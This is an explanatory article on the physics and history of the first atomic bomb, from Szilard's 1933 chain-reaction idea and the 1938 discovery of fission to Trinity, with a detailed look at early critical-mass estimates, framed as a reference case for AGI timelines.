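# From the discovery of nuclear fission to the first atomic bomb: how long it took, why, and what it says about AGI

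## What is an atomic bomb, and what happened between 1933 and 1945?

An atomic bomb is a weapon that gets its energy from splitting the nuclei of uranium or plutonium atoms. Two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, discovered this splitting in December 1938, and physicists soon named it fission. Six years and seven months after the discovery, on 16 July 1945, the United States exploded the first bomb in New Mexico, in a test code-named Trinity. In August, American aircraft dropped one bomb on Hiroshima and another on Nagasaki. The Manhattan Project, the American wartime program to develop the weapon, built all three bombs.

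Because that interval was so short, the bomb is often used as a comparison in debates about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, presents the bomb as a reference case for people trying to build transformative technologies today, including AI, but warns that their work will not necessarily follow the same course. How well the comparison holds depends partly on what made the bomb hard to build, which takes a little nuclear physics to understand.

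### Nuclei, neutrons and isotopes

An atom has a small, heavy nucleus with light, negatively charged electrons around it. The nucleus contains protons, which carry a positive charge, and neutrons, which carry none. The number of protons determines the chemical element, so every uranium atom has 92. Atoms of the same element can have different numbers of neutrons, and these variants are called isotopes.

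Natural uranium is almost entirely a mixture of two isotopes, uranium-238 and uranium-235. The number in each name is the total of protons and neutrons; uranium-238 has 146 neutrons and uranium-235 has 143. *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), a short official history from the US Department of Energy, puts uranium-238 at more than 99 percent of the metal and uranium-235 at only 0.7 percent, or about one atom in 140. Ordinary chemical processes cannot separate the two because chemical behavior depends on electrons, and both isotopes have the same number of them.

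In the early 1930s physicists studied nuclei by firing protons at them. Protons and nuclei are both positively charged, so they repel each other, and only about one proton in a million hit a nucleus. James Chadwick, a physicist at Cambridge, identified the neutron in 1932. Nuclei do not repel neutrons, because neutrons have no charge. In 1934 Enrico Fermi's group in Rome began bombarding one element after another with neutrons. They found that slow neutrons worked best; a slow neutron spends longer near each nucleus it passes. When they bombarded uranium, they thought they had made new, heavier elements, but they had split the uranium nucleus.

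### Fission

Hahn and Strassmann exposed the mistake through chemical analysis. They irradiated uranium with neutrons, separated the products, and found barium, an element a little over half as heavy as uranium. Lise Meitner, Hahn's longtime collaborator, had fled Germany earlier that year. She and her nephew Otto Frisch explained the result over Christmas by treating the nucleus as a drop of liquid. Something like surface tension holds the drop together, while the repulsion between its 92 protons pushes it apart. An incoming neutron adds enough energy to stretch the drop, and past a certain point the repulsion is stronger and the drop splits in two.

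The two fragments are both positively charged, so they fly apart at great speed. Mumpower (2026), in *Nuclear fission*, puts the total energy released at about 200 million electronvolts (MeV, a unit used for nuclear energies) per fission, with about 168 MeV in the fragments' motion. A typical chemical reaction releases around a millionth as much energy as a fission. If every nucleus in a kilogram of uranium-235 split, the energy would match that released by burning roughly 2,700 metric tons of coal.

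Albert Einstein's equation E = mc² correctly gives the total energy released by fission, since the fragments weigh slightly less than the original nucleus. Popular accounts often trace the bomb to this equation, but *A bomb without Einstein?* (Wellerstein, 2014) points out that it does not show how to release the energy, or whether that is possible. Physics students routinely calculate nearly the same total from the electrical repulsion between the fragments alone.

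### The chain reaction

A single fission releases far too little energy to be useful. But each fission also releases two or three neutrons, which can split other nuclei and release more neutrons, in a process called a chain reaction. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of a chain reaction in 1933, five years before the discovery of fission, and had beryllium in mind as the element, according to *Enrico Fermi and the Physics and Engineering of a nuclear pile* (2008).

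Suppose that each fission causes exactly two more. One fission leads to two, then four, then eight. Ten doublings give about a thousand fissions, twenty give about a million, and after eighty the number is

2⁸⁰ ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁴.

If the number of atoms splitting starts at one and doubles eighty times, it reaches about 1.2 × 10²⁴. That many atoms of uranium-235 weigh about 470 grams, since 6.0 × 10²³ of them weigh 235 grams. Adding the atoms split in all the earlier generations roughly doubles the total, to a little under a kilogram. Eighty doublings can take place in a millionth of a second, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Explosive chain reaction*. A kilogram of uranium-235 that splits in this way releases as much energy as 18,000 tons of TNT.

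Because each generation is as large as all the earlier ones combined, half of the energy appears in the last doubling and 99.9 percent of it in the last ten. Those ten take about an eighth of a millionth of a second. A reaction that stops ten doublings early therefore releases about a thousandth of the energy of the full explosion. The reaction tends to stop itself, because the energy already released heats the uranium and makes it expand, and neutrons begin to escape between the nuclei without hitting any. A bomb works only if most of the chain reaction happens before the material has time to move apart.

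### Critical mass

Most neutrons in ordinary uranium never split a nucleus. In 1945 the physicist Henry Smyth wrote the government's first public account of the project. Its second chapter, now online at the Nuclear Weapon Archive as *Statement Of The Problem*, lists four things that can happen to a neutron: it can escape from the uranium, be absorbed by uranium without causing fission, be absorbed by an impurity, or cause a fission. Let *k* be the average number of neutrons from each fission that cause another. In the doubling example, *k* was 2. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1, continues at a steady rate if *k* is exactly 1, and grows if *k* is above 1.

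Escape is the neutron loss that depends on the size of the lump of uranium. Fissions produce neutrons throughout the lump's volume, but neutrons escape through its surface. Doubling the radius of a sphere multiplies its volume by eight and its surface by only four, so the share of neutrons that escapes falls by roughly half. The critical mass is the smallest amount of material, in a given shape and surroundings, that produces enough neutrons to balance the losses and sustain a chain reaction. In the summer of 1940, physicists commonly guessed that the critical mass of uranium-235 was between one and a hundred kilograms.

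Making the lump larger does not reduce the other losses relative to fission. Absorption by uranium-238 and fission both happen throughout the volume, so they increase together as the lump grows. This is why no lump of pure natural uranium, however large, will sustain a chain reaction on its own.

Critical mass also depends on density, purity and design, according to *critical mass*, a page in the Department of Energy's online history of the project. Squeezing the material lowers the critical mass because it brings the nuclei closer together, so a neutron is more likely to hit one before reaching the surface. A surrounding layer that bounces escaping neutrons back in also lowers it.

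### Slow neutrons for a reactor, fast ones for a bomb

The two isotopes of uranium respond differently to neutrons. A uranium-235 nucleus needs about 5.8 MeV to split, and absorbing even a very slow neutron supplies about 6.5 MeV. A uranium-238 nucleus needs about 5.9 MeV, but absorbing a slow neutron supplies only about 4.8 MeV, so it splits only if the neutron is moving fast enough to bring the missing 1 MeV or so. Many of the neutrons that fission releases start out that fast, but collisions soon slow them below the threshold, so uranium-238 cannot sustain a chain reaction.

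Physicists express how likely a nucleus is to react with a passing neutron as a cross section, an imaginary target area measured in barns (one barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimeters). Mumpower gives uranium-235 a fission cross section of about 580 barns for slow neutrons and 1 to 2 barns for fast ones.

That difference makes a reactor possible with natural uranium. Neutrons leave a fission at an average of about 20 million meters a second. Once they have slowed to a couple of thousand meters a second, a uranium-235 nucleus is more than 200 times as likely to split as a uranium-238 nucleus is to capture the neutron (Reed, 2020, *Piles of piles*). Uranium-238 is about 140 times as common, so fissions outnumber captures by about 1.4 to 1, and a chain reaction can be possible. In Reed's account, slowing the neutrons has in effect the same result as enriching the uranium.

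Uranium-238 absorbs neutrons very strongly at certain intermediate speeds, so the neutrons need to slow down away from the uranium. Reactor builders place lumps of uranium at intervals inside a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Light nuclei do this best, just as a billiard ball loses more speed when it hits another billiard ball than when it hits a cannonball. Graphite works, and so does heavy water, in which each hydrogen atom has an extra neutron. Ordinary water absorbs too many neutrons. Movable rods of absorbing material control the rate of the reaction. Fermi and his colleagues called such an assembly a pile because it was a heap of uranium and graphite.

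A bomb has to run on fast neutrons. Slow neutrons travel at 2,000 meters a second, compared with 20 million for fast ones, so the whole reaction would take milliseconds instead of a millionth of a second. Long before the eightieth doubling, the heat would drive the uranium apart and end the reaction in what Ord calls a fizzle. For much the same reason, a reactor that runs out of control melts but cannot explode like an atomic bomb. A natural-uranium pile is also far too big to carry in an aircraft. A bomb therefore needs a material that fast neutrons split readily, with little uranium-238 to slow and absorb them.

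### Two routes to a bomb

One such material is uranium-235. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 by separating it from uranium-238. Because the two isotopes behave the same way chemically, they have to be separated by their difference in mass, which is little more than one percent. A magnetic field, for example, bends the path of a lighter charged atom slightly more than that of a heavier one. Physicists could already separate isotopes this way in 1940, but only in tiny quantities. By Gosling's figures, a single instrument of the time would have needed 27,000 years to collect one gram of uranium-235. Nobody had yet separated the isotopes of any element on a large scale except those of hydrogen, where one isotope weighs twice as much as the other.

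The other material is plutonium, which a reactor produces as it runs. Uranium-238 absorbs some of the reactor's neutrons and becomes uranium-239, which is unstable. Within days, two of its neutrons change into protons one after the other, turning uranium (element 92) into neptunium (93) and then plutonium (94). Glenn Seaborg's group at Berkeley identified plutonium in February 1941, and by May Seaborg had shown that plutonium-239 was 1.7 times as likely to fission as uranium-235. Neutron capture by uranium-238 makes a chain reaction harder to start, but it also provided a way to make bomb material from the common isotope. Chemists can separate plutonium from uranium because they are different elements.

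The two materials went into different kinds of bomb. A gun-type bomb fires one piece of uranium-235 at another. Each piece is too small to sustain a chain reaction, but together they exceed the critical mass. An implosion bomb uses ordinary explosives to compress plutonium, which lowers the critical mass below the amount of plutonium in the bomb. The United States used the gun-type bomb on Hiroshima and an implosion bomb on Nagasaki (Nuclear Museum, *Science Behind the Atom Bomb*, 2014).

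The Americans pursued two routes to a bomb at once, and Ord compares their difficulties. The gun-type bomb was easy to design, but separating the uranium for it took an enormous industrial effort. Plutonium was comparatively cheap to make, but the implosion bomb that used it was hard to design.

### From the first idea to Nagasaki

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr brought the news of fission to the United States in January 1939, and within weeks laboratories in Europe and America had confirmed it and detected the extra neutrons. That August Einstein, with Szilard's help, wrote to President Franklin Roosevelt that a uranium bomb was conceivable and that Germany might be working on one. Roosevelt appointed a small committee in response.

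The case for a practical weapon came from Britain, where Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, both refugees working in Birmingham, argued in a March 1940 memorandum that a uranium-235 bomb was feasible. The National Archives' catalogue entry *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* notes the memorandum's part in the creation of the code-named MAUD Committee, a group of British scientists who studied the question for their government. The committee reported in July 1941 that a bomb could be built. In August 1942 the US Army set up the Manhattan Engineer District, which gave the Manhattan Project its name. Fermi, by then in Chicago, started the first reactor that December.

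| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1932 | James Chadwick identifies the neutron |
| 1933 | Leo Szilard thinks of a neutron chain reaction |
| December 1938 | Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discover fission |
| 2 August 1939 | Albert Einstein writes to President Roosevelt |
| March 1940 | Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls write their memorandum |
| July 1941 | The MAUD Committee reports that a bomb is feasible |
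| 13 August 1942 | The US Army establishes the Manhattan Engineer District |
| 2 December 1942 | The first reactor goes critical in Chicago |
| 16 July 1945 | Trinity, the first test of an atomic bomb |
| 6 August 1945 | The United States bombs Hiroshima |
| 9 August 1945 | The United States bombs Nagasaki |

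## Should the clock start in 1933, 1938 or 1942?

The bomb took six years and seven months, counting from the discovery of fission to the Trinity test. Other starting points are also defensible, and the longest resulting interval is four times the shortest.

| Start | Time to Trinity | What physicists had | What they lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1933: Szilard thinks of a neutron chain reaction | 11 years 10 months | The neutron, and the idea that one neutron might release two | Any element in which this happens |
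| December 1938: Hahn and Strassmann discover fission | 6 years 7 months | A reaction that neutrons start and that releases about 200 MeV | A count of the neutrons released, and the knowledge that slow neutrons split mainly uranium-235 |
| March 1940: Frisch and Peierls write their memorandum | 5 years 4 months | An argument that a uranium-235 bomb was feasible | Plutonium, a working chain reaction, and more than traces of separated uranium-235 |
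| August 1942: the US Army sets up the Manhattan Engineer District | 2 years 11 months | Plutonium, the MAUD report and government backing | A working chain reaction, and bomb material in useful amounts |

### Rutherford's "moonshine"

Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, spoke about transforming atoms at the British Association's meeting in Leicester on 11 September 1933. *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), a report on the session in *Nature*, summarized his warning that hopes of getting power from this work were "the merest moonshine". *Splitting the Atom* (1933), a telegram from London dated the same day and printed in the Ashburton Guardian, also uses the word "moonshine". Rutherford's biographer later gave a fuller version, in which Rutherford doubted that anyone would ever control atomic energy well enough for it to have commercial value.

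Rutherford was right about the methods physicists were then using. At the same session, John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton described a machine that split light nuclei with protons of 0.7 MeV. Only about one proton in a million hit a nucleus, so the machine used around 700,000 MeV for each hit. Even a fission, which nobody yet knew about, would have released only 200 MeV. But Rutherford was wrong to say "ever". Chadwick had identified the neutron the year before, and the *Nature* report already predicted that it would be a very powerful research tool.

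Szilard, a refugee from Berlin living in London, read about the speech in the newspapers. He later recalled that, while waiting to cross a street, he realized Rutherford would be wrong if there were an element that neutrons could split and that gave off two neutrons for each one it absorbed. A large enough mass of it could sustain a chain reaction. In the recollection that UC San Diego's *Szilard and the Idea of a new bomb* reproduces, he said he did not see how to find such an element. Elsewhere he placed the speech in August, September or October, and historians dispute exactly when he had the idea, so the date in the table is less precise than it looks.

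### What Szilard patented

Szilard applied for a British patent in March 1934. He later moved the chain reaction into a separate application, which he assigned to the Admiralty because he knew of no other way to keep it secret. The Patent Office accepted it in 1936 but did not publish it until 1949.

Anyone who opens the patent expecting an early design for a reactor will be disappointed. Its worked example is a chain that runs through carbon and beryllium:

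¹²C + ²n → ¹³C + ¹n

⁹Be + ¹n → ⁸Be + ²n

Here ¹n is an ordinary neutron and ²n is a pair of neutrons bound together, a particle that nobody had observed. Carbon absorbs the pair and releases a single neutron. Beryllium absorbs that neutron and releases a pair, which goes back to the carbon. Each round would yield about 3.3 MeV, roughly a sixtieth of the energy of a fission. More importantly, each round ends with the same number of particles it started with, so the reaction cannot grow (*k*, as used for critical mass, is at most 1).

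Szilard also suggested that beryllium might absorb one neutron and release two. That would give a growing chain, but the reaction uses up 1.67 MeV instead of releasing energy. His error was understandable, because the published mass of helium was wrong and made it look as if beryllium should fall apart and give off energy. By the final version, in April 1935, he still had no element that he knew would work. He was insisting that a chain needed two "isotopes of the neutron", and one of his examples used a particle made of four neutrons.

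A passage in the March 1934 application came much closer to the truth, but it does not appear in the patent as granted. In it Szilard described chain reactions carried by ordinary neutrons alone, which would need what he called a metastable element, one heavy enough to break into parts and release energy. He gave uranium and thorium as examples. He was right about uranium, but he picked the two elements because they emit alpha particles (helium nuclei) spontaneously, which does not show that a neutron can split them.

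The same passage appears in an undated draft among Szilard's papers, *Transmutation of chemical elements*, along with some mathematics that has aged far better than the carbon and beryllium. Szilard considered neutrons wandering through a hollow sphere of material. If *s* is the density of neutrons at a distance *r* from the center, then

D · d²(rs)/dr² + A · rs = 0, where D = aw/3 and A = w/(fa).

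The first term describes neutrons spreading out and the second describes new ones appearing. The letter *a* stands for the average distance a neutron travels between collisions, *w* for its speed, and *f* for the number of collisions it takes, on average, to produce one new neutron. For a large sphere with nothing around it, the equation gives a critical thickness of

l = (π/2) · a · √(f/3).

The neutrons' speed cancels out of the formula. If neutrons traveled 5 centimeters between collisions and needed 12 collisions to produce a new neutron, the critical thickness would be about 16 centimeters. Szilard wrote that he could produce an explosion with a layer thicker than the critical value. This is the reasoning behind critical mass, several years early. But he had no value of *f* for any real substance, so he could not use the formula to work out whether a bomb would need a few centimeters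 of material or was impossible.

Wellerstein went through Szilard's patent line by line and concludes that it described neither a bomb nor really a reactor, and that a reasonable person in 1934 could have dismissed it. He thinks its value came later, because when physicists discovered fission, Szilard had already thought through what it might lead to. A reader who had studied Szilard's patents objected in the comments that this gives Szilard too little credit, since he had named uranium and written about an explosion, and the faulty masses were other people's measurements. Wellerstein replied that the reader was picking out the correct parts in hindsight and ignoring everything around them.

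The draft clearly shows that Szilard had explosions in mind, so the objector is right on that point, but Wellerstein is right about the patent as granted. Their disagreement matters little for the choice of a starting date, because neither of them thinks Szilard knew of a reaction that would work.

Szilard planned to hire somebody to test all 92 elements in turn for one that could sustain a chain reaction, and thought £2,000 would cover it. The chemist Chaim Weizmann tried to raise the money and failed. The physicist Patrick Blackett told Szilard that he would have no luck with such fantastic ideas in England.

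### How physicists split uranium without noticing

Fermi's group in Rome was already bombarding the elements one by one, but it was looking for new radioactive substances, not extra neutrons. Its neutron source was a small glass tube of beryllium powder and radon that gave about a million neutrons a second. Fermi (1934), in *Possible Production of Elements of Atomic Number Higher than 92*, reported that 47 of the first 68 elements had become radioactive. Uranium produced a confusing mixture, with at least five different rates of decay.

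The group tried to identify the substance in this mixture that decayed with a period of 13 minutes. They dissolved the uranium, added a known element, separated that element out again chemically, and checked whether the 13-minute radioactivity went with it. If it did not, the unknown substance was a different element. Fermi ruled out uranium and a series of lighter elements down to lead (number 82) this way. That left the possibility of a new element, number 93, though he wrote that it was premature to settle on any explanation.

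He tested nothing lighter than lead. This was a sensible place to stop, because in every neutron reaction whose product his group had identified, the new element was at most two places from the old one in the periodic table. Lead is ten places below uranium, and barium is 36 places below it.

Ida Noddack, a German chemist, noticed the gap that same year and suggested that a heavy nucleus hit by neutrons might break "into several large fragments" (translation quoted in Physics Today's *Ida Noddack*, 2016). These would be isotopes of known elements far from uranium in the periodic table. She was well placed to criticize a claim about element 93 because she had helped discover rhenium and, according to GDCh, the German chemical society, had used X-rays to show that another supposed sample of element 93 was a mixture of tungsten and vanadium.

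Other researchers ignored her suggestion. Nobody had seen a nucleus do this, and she offered no experiment to show that it could. Her reputation may also have hurt her. She and her husband Walter had announced the discovery of element 43 but could never isolate it, and Fermi reputedly held the dispute over that claim against her, according to Physics Today's *Explaining a few discoveries*. Hahn admitted after receiving his Nobel Prize that he should have paid her paper more attention. Noddack later worked under the Nazi university system, which probably influenced postwar opinion of her, but *Ida Noddack and the trouble with element 43* finds that her contemporaries were already belittling her work before the war.

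In Berlin, Meitner, Hahn and Strassmann took up Fermi's experiments. *The Beginning of the Nuclear Age* (2020) counts a dozen papers they had published by 1938 in support of new elements beyond uranium. They may have had the crucial evidence of fission by 1936. According to a letter in Physics Today's *Lise Meitner and the discovery of fission*, Strassmann told Meitner that year that he had found barium in irradiated uranium, and she told him to leave the matter to the physicists and throw his results away.

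### The experiment that settled it

In the autumn of 1938 Hahn and Strassmann got a result that finally forced scientists to reconsider the old explanation. They found several radioactive substances that came out of solution together with barium. Radium, element 88, behaves very much like barium, so they assumed the substances were radium. But a uranium nucleus would have to emit two alpha particles to become radium, and it was hard to see how a slow neutron could supply enough energy for that.

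So they checked, using a standard method for concentrating radium. When barium bromide crystallizes slowly from a solution that also contains radium, the radium collects in the crystals. Hahn and Strassmann (1939), in *Concerning the Existence of Alkaline Earth Metals Resulting from Neutron Irradiation*, report that their "radium" instead stayed evenly spread through the barium. They repeated the procedure with genuine radium isotopes, which concentrated as usual. Then they put genuine radium and their own product into the same solution. Only the genuine radium concentrated, so the fault could not lie in their technique.

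The natural conclusion was that the product was barium. Hahn and Strassmann wrote that as chemists they ought to say so, but that as "nuclear chemists" working close to physics, "we cannot bring ourselves yet to take such a drastic step". They acknowledged that a series of coincidences might have misled them. But they also noticed that the mass numbers of barium and technetium, 138 and 101, add up to 239, the mass number of a uranium-238 nucleus that has absorbed a neutron. The journal received the paper on 22 December. Over the following days, Meitner and Frisch explained the result using the liquid-drop model, which removed the main reason for hesitating.

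### Was the timing of the discovery luck?

The evidence suggests that fission would have been discovered soon after December 1938 even if the Germans had not found it then. That makes the date a more reasonable place to start the clock than if the discovery had been a lucky find that could easily have come ten years later. Philip Abelson, a young physicist in Ernest Lawrence's laboratory at Berkeley, was studying the same uranium products as the Germans. In a letter that Wellerstein quotes, Lawrence wrote after the war that if the Germans had not published, "we would have found it within a few weeks".

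Lawrence had reasons to exaggerate, since Abelson worked for him and he was using the story to argue that keeping basic science secret is pointless. But evidence from Paris supports his claim. Irène Joliot-Curie and Pavle Savitch had found a uranium product there that behaved much like lanthanum, which is barium's neighbor in the periodic table. They believed they had separated it from lanthanum, so it had to be something else. Hahn and Strassmann suspected that a mixture of substances had misled the Paris team. One more careful separation in Paris might have been enough to discover fission. Even if Lawrence exaggerated somewhat, a delay of months seems much more likely than a delay of years.

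The discovery could much more easily have come earlier by chance. Fermi's group had been splitting uranium since 1934, and Noddack had suggested what to look for. By the summer of 1934, Szilard also had a suitable neutron source. Working with T. A. Chalmers at a London hospital, he used radiation from radium to knock neutrons out of beryllium. These neutrons were slow and fission neutrons are fast, so he could have told them apart if he had aimed his source at uranium. Physics Today's *On the belated discovery of fission* calls the timing of the discovery one of the great what-ifs of world history.

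If fission had been discovered in 1934, the interval from discovery to weapon might well have been longer, because Europe was not yet at war and governments had less reason to pay for a bomb.

### The chain reaction becomes obvious

Once physicists knew about fission, many of them almost at once had the idea that had drawn so little interest when Szilard raised it in 1934. Mumpower names Szilard and Fermi among those who quickly saw what extra neutrons would mean for both power and weapons.

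There was good reason to expect fission to release neutrons, because heavy nuclei need more neutrons per proton than medium-sized ones do. A uranium-235 nucleus that has absorbed a neutron contains 144 neutrons. Suppose it splits into barium and krypton, whose 56 and 36 protons add up to uranium's 92. The heaviest stable isotopes of those two elements hold 82 and 50 neutrons, or 132 together, which leaves 12 too many. Most of the surplus stays in the fragments and turns into protons over time, but it would be surprising if none escaped. Hahn and Strassmann predicted free neutrons in their second paper on fission, in February 1939.

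Physicists still had to measure how many neutrons escaped. Szilard feared a German bomb, so he wanted them to keep the result secret, and he persuaded several of them to hold back results. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris refused and published its neutron count in April. Katja Grace studied Szilard's efforts as a possible lesson for people worried about AI. She concludes that the Paris paper led several powers to start nuclear weapons programs, according to *New report*, a summary by MIRI, the AI safety institute that released her study. She also finds that the 1934 patent neither kept the idea secret nor brought it to the military's attention.

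By May 1939, five months after Hahn and Strassmann sent off their paper, the possibility of an explosion was in print. In *Control of the Chain Reaction involved in Fission of the Uranium Nucleus*, published in *Nature*, Adler and von Halban (1939) wrote that there were enough neutrons to make a self-sustaining chain seem possible, and warned that a system rich in uranium might explode. Hans von Halban belonged to the Paris team.

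Enough neutrons per fission did not guarantee a chain reaction, because *k* still had to exceed 1 after all the losses in a real pile. In June 1940, a year after the *Nature* paper, the American researchers still did not know whether a chain reaction was possible at all, whether anyone could separate uranium-235 on a large scale, or whether anyone could obtain moderators and other materials that were pure enough. According to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, Smyth's full account of the project, these questions determined the next year and a half of work. Nearly all the American research on the chain reaction was then taking place at Columbia University.

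The US Army had been in charge of building the bomb for a few months before anyone showed that a self-sustaining chain reaction would work. *Splitting the atom before the atom had been split* (2024) notes that the first reactor did not run until December 1942.

### Which start answers which question

September 1933 is the right start for measuring how long a technology takes to arrive after someone first thinks of it, but it is hard to decide whose idea counts. In 1913 H. G. Wells wrote *The World Set Free*, a novel in which atomic bombs destroy the world's major cities, and Szilard read it the year before he had his own idea. Counting from Wells gives 32 years. Szilard's idea was much better because it included a mechanism, but that mechanism needed an element with a property that no element was then known to have. Historians single out his idea because the discovery of fission later supplied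 that property. A forecaster in 1934 would have had no good way to tell it apart from proposals that went nowhere, so the figure of 11 years and 10 months depends heavily on hindsight.

December 1938 has no such problem, because physicists understood within weeks that fission might lead to a bomb and could have started a clock then. It is the best start for measuring how long it took to get from a sound physical basis to a working device. March 1940 suits a narrower version of the question. Physicists already had a reason to think that a chain reaction was possible, and Frisch and Peierls gave them a reason to think that it could power a practical bomb. Starting then shortens the total by 15 months.

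Counting from the last date, August 1942, when the Army set up its district, the serious effort took just under three years. That starting point is partly an accident of administration, because Vannevar Bush, who ran the American government's wartime research, had already taken the uranium work away from a slow-moving committee in late 1941 and sped it up. Counting from then gives a little over three and a half years. Either figure is a fair measure of the program, but not of how long the bomb took once the physics was known. By August 1942, 44 of the 79 months between the discovery of fission and Trinity had passed, and in that time scientists had established that a bomb was worth a program on that scale.

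## How did estimates of the uranium needed fall from tons to kilograms?

In 1940 physicists could separate only traces of uranium-235, so a bomb that needed tons of it looked impossible, but one that needed a few kilograms looked more feasible. Whether a bomb seemed practical therefore depended largely on estimates of the critical mass. These fell from 40 tons in May 1939 to 600 grams in March 1940, and both figures were badly wrong. The modern value for a bare sphere of pure uranium-235 is about 46 kilograms.

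Better measurements had little to do with the fall. The people who produced the two figures were calculating the critical mass of different materials.

### Perrin's 40 tons

The French physicist Francis Perrin published the first estimate in May 1939. He calculated 40 metric tons, or 12 tons with a tamper (a neutron-reflecting layer). Later accounts disagree about whether he meant uranium oxide or uranium-235. Reed shows in *Francis Perrin's 1939 Analysis of Uranium Criticality* that he meant uranium oxide with the natural mixture of isotopes, not the enriched uranium that a weapon would need.

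Perrin's estimate of the critical mass can't be compared with a true value, because no amount of natural uranium can sustain a chain reaction with fast neutrons. *Predictions of critical radii for reactors and bombs 1939–45* (2025) criticizes how he treated the tamper but finds his method of calculation correct. With accurate cross sections, the same method would have shown that his oxide had no critical mass.

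Rudolf Peierls, in Birmingham, tried to improve on Perrin's method and submitted a paper that June. He worked out how the critical radius depends on the number of neutrons per fission and on two cross sections, one for fission and one for scattering (collisions in which a neutron bounces off a nucleus). He derived a formula for each of two extreme cases but put in no numbers because he had no reliable ones. Reed later used modern values in *Rudolf Peierls’ 1939 Analysis of Critical Conditions in Neutron Multiplication*, and the average of the two formulas gives a critical mass about 14 percent above the 45 kilograms that Reed gets from the standard theory. *Predictions of critical radii* rates Peierls's method below Perrin's, but an error of 14 percent is much smaller than the errors physicists were about to make in the cross sections.

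Peierls published his paper in a publicly available journal in October 1939. Reed thinks Peierls did not consider a bomb of pure uranium-235 until Otto Frisch raised the idea.

### The question Frisch asked

According to Reed in *Nuclear News*, Frisch asked Peierls around February 1940 what would happen if someone had a large sample of pure uranium-235. Most physicists who had considered an explosion were thinking of one driven by slow neutrons. The *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* (1940) estimated that a slow-neutron bomb would release only about as much energy as ordinary explosives.

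Removing the uranium-238 also means the neutrons don't need to be slowed, because neutrons of any speed can cause fission in pure uranium-235. Frisch and Peierls calculated that in a reaction using fast neutrons, their number would grow by a factor of *e* (about 2.7) every four billionths of a second, at least 25,000 times faster than with slow neutrons.

Ord calls the idea of a uranium-235 bomb a very small step for anyone who knew that fission chain reactions were possible. The further idea of using fast neutrons was easy to miss. He says the American program did not consider it for two years, until the British pointed it out.

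### How they got 600 grams

Frisch and Peierls assumed a density of 15 grams per cubic centimeter, 2.3 neutrons per fission, no appreciable scattering, and a fission cross section of 10⁻²³ square centimeters, or 10 barns. Their result takes four lines to reproduce:

Nuclei per cubic centimeter: *n* = 15 × 6.02 × 10²³ / 235 ≈ 3.8 × 10²²

Mean free path: *L* = 1/(*n*σ) = 1/(3.8 × 10²² × 10⁻²³) ≈ 2.6 cm

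Critical radius: *R* = 0.8 × *L* ≈ 2.1 cm

Critical mass: (4/3)π*R*³ × 15 ≈ 580 g, which they rounded to 600 g

The mean free path is the average distance a neutron travels before it hits a nucleus. The factor of 0.8 comes from Peierls's theory. A value below 1 makes sense because each fission releases 2.3 neutrons and only one has to cause another fission, so 1.3 of every 2.3, or 57 percent, can escape. A critical sphere can lose that many only if a typical neutron can get out without hitting a nucleus.

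A sphere of exactly the critical size would release very little energy, so Frisch and Peierls also estimated how the energy grows with size:

*E* = 0.2 × *M* × (*r*/τ)² × (√(*r*/*R*) − 1)

Here *M* is the mass, *r* the radius, *R* the critical radius, and τ the time in which the number of neutrons grows by a factor of *e*, which is four billionths of a second. For a sphere with twice the critical radius, weighing 4.7 kilograms, the formula gives about 4 × 10²⁰ ergs, the energy of 10,000 tons of TNT. Readers who check this against a copy of the memorandum may get a different answer, because in many copies the square root wrongly covers the "− 1", as *Comparison between historic nuclear explosion yield formulas* (2021) points out.

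They proposed making the bomb in two or more parts and bringing them together quickly at the last moment. Springs could do this for a small sphere, and a stray neutron from cosmic rays would then start the reaction within a second. They also warned that radioactive material from the explosion would drift with the wind and kill people for several miles.

To obtain the uranium-235, they suggested thermal diffusion, which separates isotopes in a gas between a hot surface and a cold one. They estimated that 100,000 tubes, each 150 centimeters long, would produce 100 grams a day at 90 percent purity. At that rate, producing the one kilogram they had in mind for a bomb would take ten days.

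### Why the answer was about 75 times too small

The critical radius of pure uranium-235 is about 8.4 centimeters, four times what Frisch and Peierls calculated. A sphere with four times the radius has 64 times the volume, and uranium metal is also about a quarter denser than they assumed. Together these differences account for the gap between their estimate of 600 grams and the actual critical mass of 46 kilograms.

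The memorandum's main error was its value for the cross section. *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project & Comparison to Today's ENDF Data* (Mark Chadwick, 2021) gives a modern value of about 1.2 barns for fast neutrons, roughly an eighth of the memorandum's 10 barns. In the memorandum's formula, the radius varies inversely with the cross section, so the mass varies with its inverse cube. A cross section that is eight times too large therefore makes the mass about 500 times too small.

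Correcting that error alone gives a critical mass of around 300 kilograms. But Frisch and Peierls also made assumptions that pushed their estimate too high, which partly offset their mistake about fission. Correcting the density lowers the figure to about 190 kilograms, because the nuclei sit closer together in denser metal. Most of the remaining difference comes from scattering, which they ignored. A neutron that bounces from nucleus to nucleus follows a zigzag path, so it passes more nuclei on its way to the surface and has more chances to cause a fission.

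### Was 10 barns a reasonable guess?

Nobody had measured how uranium-235 responds to fast neutrons, so Frisch and Peierls argued from theory that almost every collision would cause a fission. The fission cross section would then be nearly the same as the total cross section, which covers collisions of every kind. A group in Paris had measured the total for natural uranium at 10 to 11 barns, and Mark Chadwick thinks this result influenced the value Frisch and Peierls chose for the fission cross section of uranium-235. Pearson (2024), in *Comments on the Frisch-Peierls Estimate of the Critical Mass*, argues that their choice was not unreasonable at the time.

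*Frisch's likely path to the 2.1 cm critical radius* (2026) is much harsher. It treats the figure of 10 barns, twenty times the fission cross section known in 1940, as made up, and notes that physicists already knew the scattering cross section was large.

Merle Tuve's group in Washington had measured a fission cross section of 0.003 barns for natural uranium at 0.6 MeV. Uranium-238 hardly splits at that energy, so nearly all the fissions must have come from uranium-235, which makes up one nucleus in 140. Multiplying by 140 gives a cross section of about 0.4 barns for uranium-235. Tuve's measurement appeared in Niels Bohr and John Wheeler's 1939 paper on fission. Frisch and Peierls knew the paper, and Mark Chadwick finds it strange that they seem to have missed the measurement.

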